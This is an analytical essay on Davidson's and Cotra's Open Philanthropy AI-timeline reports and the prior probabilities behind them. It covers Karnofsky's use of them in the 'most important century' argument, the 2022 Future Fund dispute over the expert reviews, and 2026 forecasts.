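Open Philanthropy meant the reports to affect its spending. Karnofsky wrote that it produced them to inform grants aimed at the long-term future, and Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, referred to a worldview that "informs our AI-related grantmaking". Neither statement links a specific grant to any one report.

The closest thing to testimony is the 2025 LessWrong discussion started by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had received money from Open Philanthropy. He believed that the funder's long timelines and low estimates of catastrophic risk had controlled its grants, and he asked insiders for contrary evidence from before ChatGPT's release. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's timelines and Carlsmith's risk estimate were representative of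 the organisation's view.

A researcher who had worked at a centre funded by Open Philanthropy agreed that the organisation's median forecast in 2020 was about 30 years away. He remembered Davidson's 2021 report as giving significantly longer timelines than Cotra's. But he thought beliefs about timelines made little difference to grants for technical research, because almost everyone prefers to act on scenarios where AI comes soon, which are easier to influence. He also recalled a staff member refusing to tell him their opinion in case grantees adapted to it. Another commenter had the impression that most AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than 30 years or risks above 10%.

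Karnofsky replied that a 10–50% chance by 2036 had "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action". He said that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He also thought that following the advice of people with the shortest timelines would often have made its grants worse, for instance by moving money from policy to alignment research.

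These are recollections by people with a stake in the answer, and none names a grant that depended on Davidson's report. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* goes further and says Cotra's report probably made effective altruists' policies worse, but gives no example of a policy that changed. The documents support a more modest account, in which Karnofsky gave AI risk a high priority in 2016, partly because of his forecast for 2036, and the programme that produced both reports then examined a belief that Open Philanthropy was already acting on.

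### How the reports look in 2026

The blogger Scott Alexander reassessed Cotra's report in detail in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He credited her with expecting that computation would drive progress, and judged her forecasts of spending and hardware prices to be close. Her largest error was underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, but later data from Epoch AI put the gain at about threefold a year, which is a halving every seven or eight months.

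She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress than that, because nobody could optimise directly for a transformative model that didn't exist. She also warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

The error was large when combined with faster growth in computation. In Alexander's figures, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, not 3.6-fold. One of Cotra's middle anchors required about 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more than GPT-3. At constant rates, closing that gap takes 21 years at the slower pace and 11 at the faster one, which moves the date from about 2041 to 2031. Her actual median was later, partly because she also gave weight to much higher anchors. Alexander cited a similar correction by John Crox, who put Epoch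 AI's data into Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model and got AGI in 2030.

Critics see more wrong with the biological anchors report than one bad input. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and that averaging several anchors doesn't help if the process that generated them has no connection to the answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Alexander passed on a more specific objection from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer in 2000 or 2040, so they could hardly measure the state of machine learning in 2020.

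A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra had settled on her conclusion in advance because of social pressure, and that she would have adjusted some other input if her estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that he believed this less after looking into the details, because she had almost no other studies of algorithmic progress to choose from. The commenter answered that her 2022 update had shortened her timelines through about five other changes, so she could have reached an earlier date.

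Cotra's framework has still been useful to people who reject her numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of around 2030. A critic in Yudkowsky's thread asked why anyone should trust a model that gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in. Kokotajlo answered that working with it had changed his intuitions. Cotra's own views have moved much further since. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of the current acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

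Davidson's 2021 report plays little part in these arguments, and nobody could have corrected it in the same way. It has no input for how good AI systems are, so the progress that changed everyone else's forecasts counts only as more researchers, more computation and more years without AGI. Updating his calendar-year version to the end of 2025 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%. By the end of 2025, Karnofsky thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by about 2031.

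## Karnofsky's use of the report, and the dispute over it

On 17 August 2021, less than five months after Davidson's report came out, Karnofsky asked on his blog, Cold Takes, how good a forecast of transformative AI has to be before people should take it seriously. The post was part of a series arguing that the 21st century could be the most important in history. He was thinking mainly of what he called PASTA, AI that could automate essentially all the human work that drives science and technology.

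Karnofsky estimated about a two in three chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100. If it did, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happened too, he saw at least a 50% chance that whatever replaced them could create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Multiplying these gives about 33% for the first two steps and 17% for all three. He summarised the probability as 15–30%, depending on which sense of "most important" is meant.

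Many people respond that claims this wild need extremely good arguments. Karnofsky had reacted that way himself, and he tried to state the objection precisely. Someone who says their startup will be the next Google may have arguments that are hard to fault, but nearly all startups fall short of that, including those whose founders expected it. The claim therefore starts with a low prior, and the founder has to explain what makes this company different. Karnofsky went through several ways of setting a prior for his own claim.

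### Counting centuries and counting effort

The least favourable prior comes from counting centuries. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition of "human". If the future is about as long as the past, the chance that a given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

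Karnofsky replied that this century is not a random draw. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of earlier history, and if our descendants have billions of years ahead of them, we are among the earliest humans. He thought it reasonable to give a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation begins within the next 100 centuries, an average of 1 in 1,000 per century. He admitted this was still about a hundred times lower than his own figures. Raising a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 15% takes evidence about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. For 30%, the ratio is about 430.

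Karnofsky used Davidson's report to argue for a much higher starting point, at least for the AI part of the claim. If people had tried and failed to build transformative AI for thousands of years, success in the next few decades would be unlikely. But they had been trying only since 1956, and investment was growing fast, so the coming decades could contain a large share of all the effort ever made. He thought we should be somewhat agnostic, before looking at the details of AI, about whether the problem takes decades or millennia. He concluded that Davidson's probabilities were lower than his own "but not much lower", so the burden of proof was not enormous.

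The table shows how large it was. The "evidence needed" columns give the required likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence about AI if the forecast comes true divided by its probability if the forecast doesn't come true.

| AI arrives by | Karnofsky | Davidson, central | Evidence needed | Davidson, cautious | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | over 10% | 8% | 1.3 times | 1% | 11 times |
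| 2060 | about 50% | 13% | 7 times | 3% | 32 times |
| 2100 | about 67% | 20% | 8 times | 5% | 38 times |

"Not much lower" is accurate for 2036 but understates the gap for the later dates. Still, the factor of eight needed is small compared with the factor of hundreds needed under the century count.

Karnofsky also considered economic growth and the history of hype. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, while PASTA might mean growth of 100% a year or more. He found this objection reasonable, and it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. He answered that growth has mostly accelerated over economic history, and that one model of this acceleration projects explosive growth by 2043–2065. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that growth had slowed over the last few doublings of the world economy, which the critic thought had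 never happened before. Karnofsky agreed that this mattered. He said that, based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of a growth explosion this century at perhaps 5–10%, and that his higher estimate came mainly from evidence about AI.

To address hype, he relied on a review of past forecasts, which found that excessive optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts seem to have discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Current forecasts therefore don't continue an unbroken series of failed ones, though the early failures are still some reason for doubt.

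In a later post summarising the series, Karnofsky again put Davidson's report in a separate group on the burden of proof. His table listed Cotra's biological anchors and a survey of AI researchers as the sources of probability estimates. The survey implied about a 20% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. These figures are close to his own, but he noted that researchers asked differently worded questions gave much later dates, and he saw signs that respondents weren't thinking very hard about the question.

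Karnofsky needed those other sources because Davidson's figures cannot support the claim that transformative AI is more likely than not this century. The central figure for 2100 is 20%, and even the aggressive inputs give only 35%. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, largely agreed with his interpretation of the technical reports and found his forecasts reasonable, but it did not analyse the academic reviews of those reports.

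### Where a sceptic can still object

The argument persuades only readers who accept first-trial probabilities close to Davidson's. With calendar years as trials, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an 18% chance of AGI by 2100. The chance falls to 2.5% at 1/3000 and 0.8% at 1/10,000. Davidson thought anything below 1/3000 would be hard to justify, because it would mean that a serious scientific field had less than about a 3% chance of achieving one of its central aims in a century of work.

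A sceptic could reply that AGI is not an ordinary scientific aim. In the full report on Open Philanthropy's website, Davidson used the objection that AGI is unrealistic because its impact would be so large to set the upper limit of about 1/130 on the first-trial probability, which he based on the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. This limit depends on his assumption that such transformations are more likely in years of faster technical progress. Without that assumption, two transformations in roughly 10,000 years of civilisation suggest a limit of about 1 in 5,000 a year. The chance of AGI is then at most 0.3% by 2036 and 1.6% by 2100, which supports the sceptic's low prior.

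Davidson's assumption is much more believable than counting every year equally, which implies that AGI was as likely to appear in 3000 BC as in 1990. But two events are very little evidence for the size of the adjustment, and Karnofsky's readers saw Davidson's results without the argument behind this input.

The difference between AGI and transformative AI matters little here. Karnofsky thought AGI would include PASTA, while PASTA might arrive without AGI, so a prior for PASTA should be at least as high as one for AGI. Substituting AGI for transformative AI would mislead only if AGI could arrive and change little, which is hard to imagine for programs that can do virtually any cognitive task at no more than human cost.

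A bigger problem is that Davidson's prior conflicts with the century count if, as Karnofsky thought, transformative AI had at least a 25% chance of leading to a stable galactic civilisation. If the prior for such a civilisation starting this century is 1 in 1,000, the prior for transformative AI this century can be at most 0.4%, not Davidson's 20%. Davidson's figure is more credible, because the century count doesn't account for the thousands of people now trying to build AGI, when nobody was doing so before the twentieth century. A sceptic could also keep both priors by cutting the 25% to 0.5%. That would leave Karnofsky's forecast of transformative AI intact but remove most of the case that this is the most important century.

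A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly said that Karnofsky tended to conflate the two claims. Even if AI causes a revolution as big as the industrial one this century, the commenter argued, several more of that size might follow before anyone builds a stable galactic civilisation. Allowing for them could lower the chance that this century is the most important by a factor of ten or even a hundred. The commenter added that this would make little difference to what people should do now, and would have preferred Karnofsky to argue simply that AI will be "really, really big".

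Karnofsky replied that he had given the two claims separate probabilities. He accepted that the claim about the most important century was substantially less likely, but thought PASTA could speed up history so much that this century would contain many centuries' worth of events. Another commenter agreed, arguing that later revolutions might well happen within the same century. These replies depend on what happens after transformative AI arrives, which Davidson's report has no bearing on.

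Finally, Karnofsky argued that these reasons for doubt are too general. Presumably some people will live in the most important century, and we should distrust any habit of thought that would reliably lead them to deny it. This doesn't make it any more likely that ours is that century, since a rule can fail in the most important century and still be right in 999 out of a thousand. It is a better argument about what to do, because wrongly dismissing the claim in that one century could do far more harm than worrying too much in the others.

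People still make the counting argument. *The basic argument for AI safety*, a forum post, asks readers to allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. One commenter replied that any single decade has a very small chance out of all the possible ones. Davidson's calendar-year version gives a 1.3% chance of AGI in the five years from the start of 2026. Superintelligence is harder to reach than AGI, but the calculation shows that a 1% chance of AGI within five years isn't excessive, even for someone who knows nothing about current systems.

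### The 2022 exchange over the reviews

In his summary post, Karnofsky wrote that some of the expert reviews "had significant points of disagreement" with the reports, but that no report seemed to contradict a clear consensus of experts or literature. He thought his hypothesis had survived the process, and he believed it more strongly than before.

This claim was criticized a year later, during a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022 the fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who had prompted Davidson's investigation at Open Philanthropy, wrote the announcement and supplied the probabilities that entrants had to change. He put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100.

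Beckstead listed Davidson's estimate of an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 among his reasons. He said he had long thought that priors of this kind gave AGI a non-trivial chance within 20 years, and that Davidson's version was the best. He combined the estimate with expectations about hardware and algorithms, great uncertainty about how much computation AGI needs, and the progress of deep learning.

The contest rules show how much these other reasons added. An entrant could win $500,000 by lowering Beckstead's probability to 10% for 2043 or to 30% for 2100. Davidson's central curve gives 9% or 10% for 2043 and 20% for 2100. So an entrant who persuaded Beckstead that the evidence about AI added nothing to Davidson's prior would have easily passed the 2100 threshold and reached or come very close to the 2043 one.

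Beckstead also asked readers what might stop the fund from getting entries that changed its mind. Commenting under the Future Fund announcement on 26 September, nostalgebraist answered that the fund should have explained why the reviews Open Philanthropy had already commissioned hadn't changed its views. He quoted all three reviews of Davidson's report and judged them strongly negative, meaning that someone who agreed with them would not use the report's reasoning to make decisions in the way Karnofsky and Beckstead advocated.

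He also quoted Karnofsky's footnote about the reviews, then added his own comment, "Many of these reviewers disagree strongly with the reports under review." The comment is easy to mistake for part of the footnote, which only links to the reviews and lists the reports that had none.

His complaint also covered Davidson's separate report on explosive economic growth. Two of the three academic economists who reviewed its final version thought such growth very unlikely, and one of them, Dietrich Vollrath, described the probability as "Like 0% low". Nostalgebraist thought experts would be more willing to enter the contest if they could see that earlier criticism had ever changed the funders' minds, or learn why it hadn't.

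Greg Colbourn replied the next day that the reviewers had criticised Davidson's model without giving different answers. Davidson answered on 28 September, without mentioning Hanson, and pointed out that he had published a response to each review. He said the passages from Hájek and Strasser and from Halpern were about excessive precision and the use of a single probability measure, not about whether the estimate was too high or low, or whether people should worry more or less about transformative AI. He also thought the reviews were more positive than nostalgebraist had implied. He conceded that the two economists gave much lower probabilities of explosive growth than he did, but thought their reviews made it less likely that he had missed something big.

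### What the reviewers had objected to

Davidson described Halpern's review accurately. Open Philanthropy had asked Halpern whether a different range or central estimate would be more appropriate, and he did not propose one. His weighted-regret rule also does not favour ignoring AGI, since it can recommend investing in safety when maximising expected utility would not.

Criticism of a method can undermine a number without showing whether it is too high or too low. Halpern had "very little confidence" in any of the numbers, and asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on AGI arriving within the range of years his approach suggested. Beckstead, by contrast, described his own probabilities as betting odds that he considered fair. Someone who agreed with Halpern, or with the suggestion that no precise probability is permissible here, would not use Davidson's 8% as betting odds.

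Karnofsky's use is easier to defend, because he needed only a starting point that wasn't negligible. Hájek and Strasser's wider range could still weaken his case if it included low enough probabilities. A first-trial probability of 1/3000 gives a 0.5% chance of AGI by 2036, and raising that to 10% takes evidence 21 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. In the passage nostalgebraist quoted, Hájek and Strasser don't say how wide the range should be.

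Hanson's review is the best evidence for nostalgebraist's reading, so it matters that Davidson didn't address it. Hanson objected to low-percentile estimates, and the 8% by 2036 that both Karnofsky and Beckstead cited is one of them. His objection also suggests that the 8% is too high, as it would be if the true curve peaked well in the future.

Hanson's objection matters less for claims about the whole century. For 2036, Davidson's calendar-year version gives a probability 14 times that of the narrow log-normal curve. By 2100 the probabilities are 18% and 7%, less than a factor of three apart. Someone who accepted the objection would have good reason to discard the 2036 figure, but could still agree with Karnofsky that the prior probability of transformative AI this century isn't negligible.

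Nostalgebraist overstated at least Halpern's criticism when he called all three reviews strongly negative. But he was right that the reviews gave readers reason not to rely on the 8%, and Davidson's reply didn't answer that.

The Future Fund never settled the dispute. FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Open Philanthropy ran its own contest in 2023 and gave a second prize to an essay by Zach Freitas-Groff that used reference classes to set priors for an AI catastrophe. Outside the contest, it awarded $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which participants forecast existential risks. Open Philanthropy called the results the best recent challenge to its AI worldview.

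### The burden of proof in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute polled experts and superforecasters again in April and May 2026. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

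These dates are closer to Davidson's than they look. The calendar-year version of his model gives a median of about 2060 if it is updated to late 2026 and AGI is assumed to arrive this century. That assumption excludes the possibility that AI takes longer, which has most of the probability in his model. The panel's dates therefore can't settle whether transformative AI is likely this century, but they don't support treating it as absurd.

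The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless progress was deliberately and substantially slowed. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one laboratory's research.

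On Davidson's prior, a forecast for a single year needs far stronger evidence than a forecast for the century. His calendar-year version, with 70 years of failure to build AGI by the end of 2026, gives AGI a 0.27% chance of arriving in 2027. Raising that to 35% takes evidence about 200 times as likely if AGI arrives that year as if it doesn't, and raising it to 65% takes a ratio of nearly 700.

Much of that burden is easy to meet. Davidson's model puts most of the probability on dates more than a century away, and if AGI were that distant, it would be very surprising to find AI already speeding up AI research. But evidence showing only that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 would still leave 2027 with just a 10% chance on his curve. To get from there to 35–65%, the AI Futures Project needs evidence 5 to 16 times as likely if AGI arrives in 2027 as if it arrives in the following nine years.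 An acceleration in research is some evidence for 2027, but how much depends on how fast the acceleration continues and what could slow it down.
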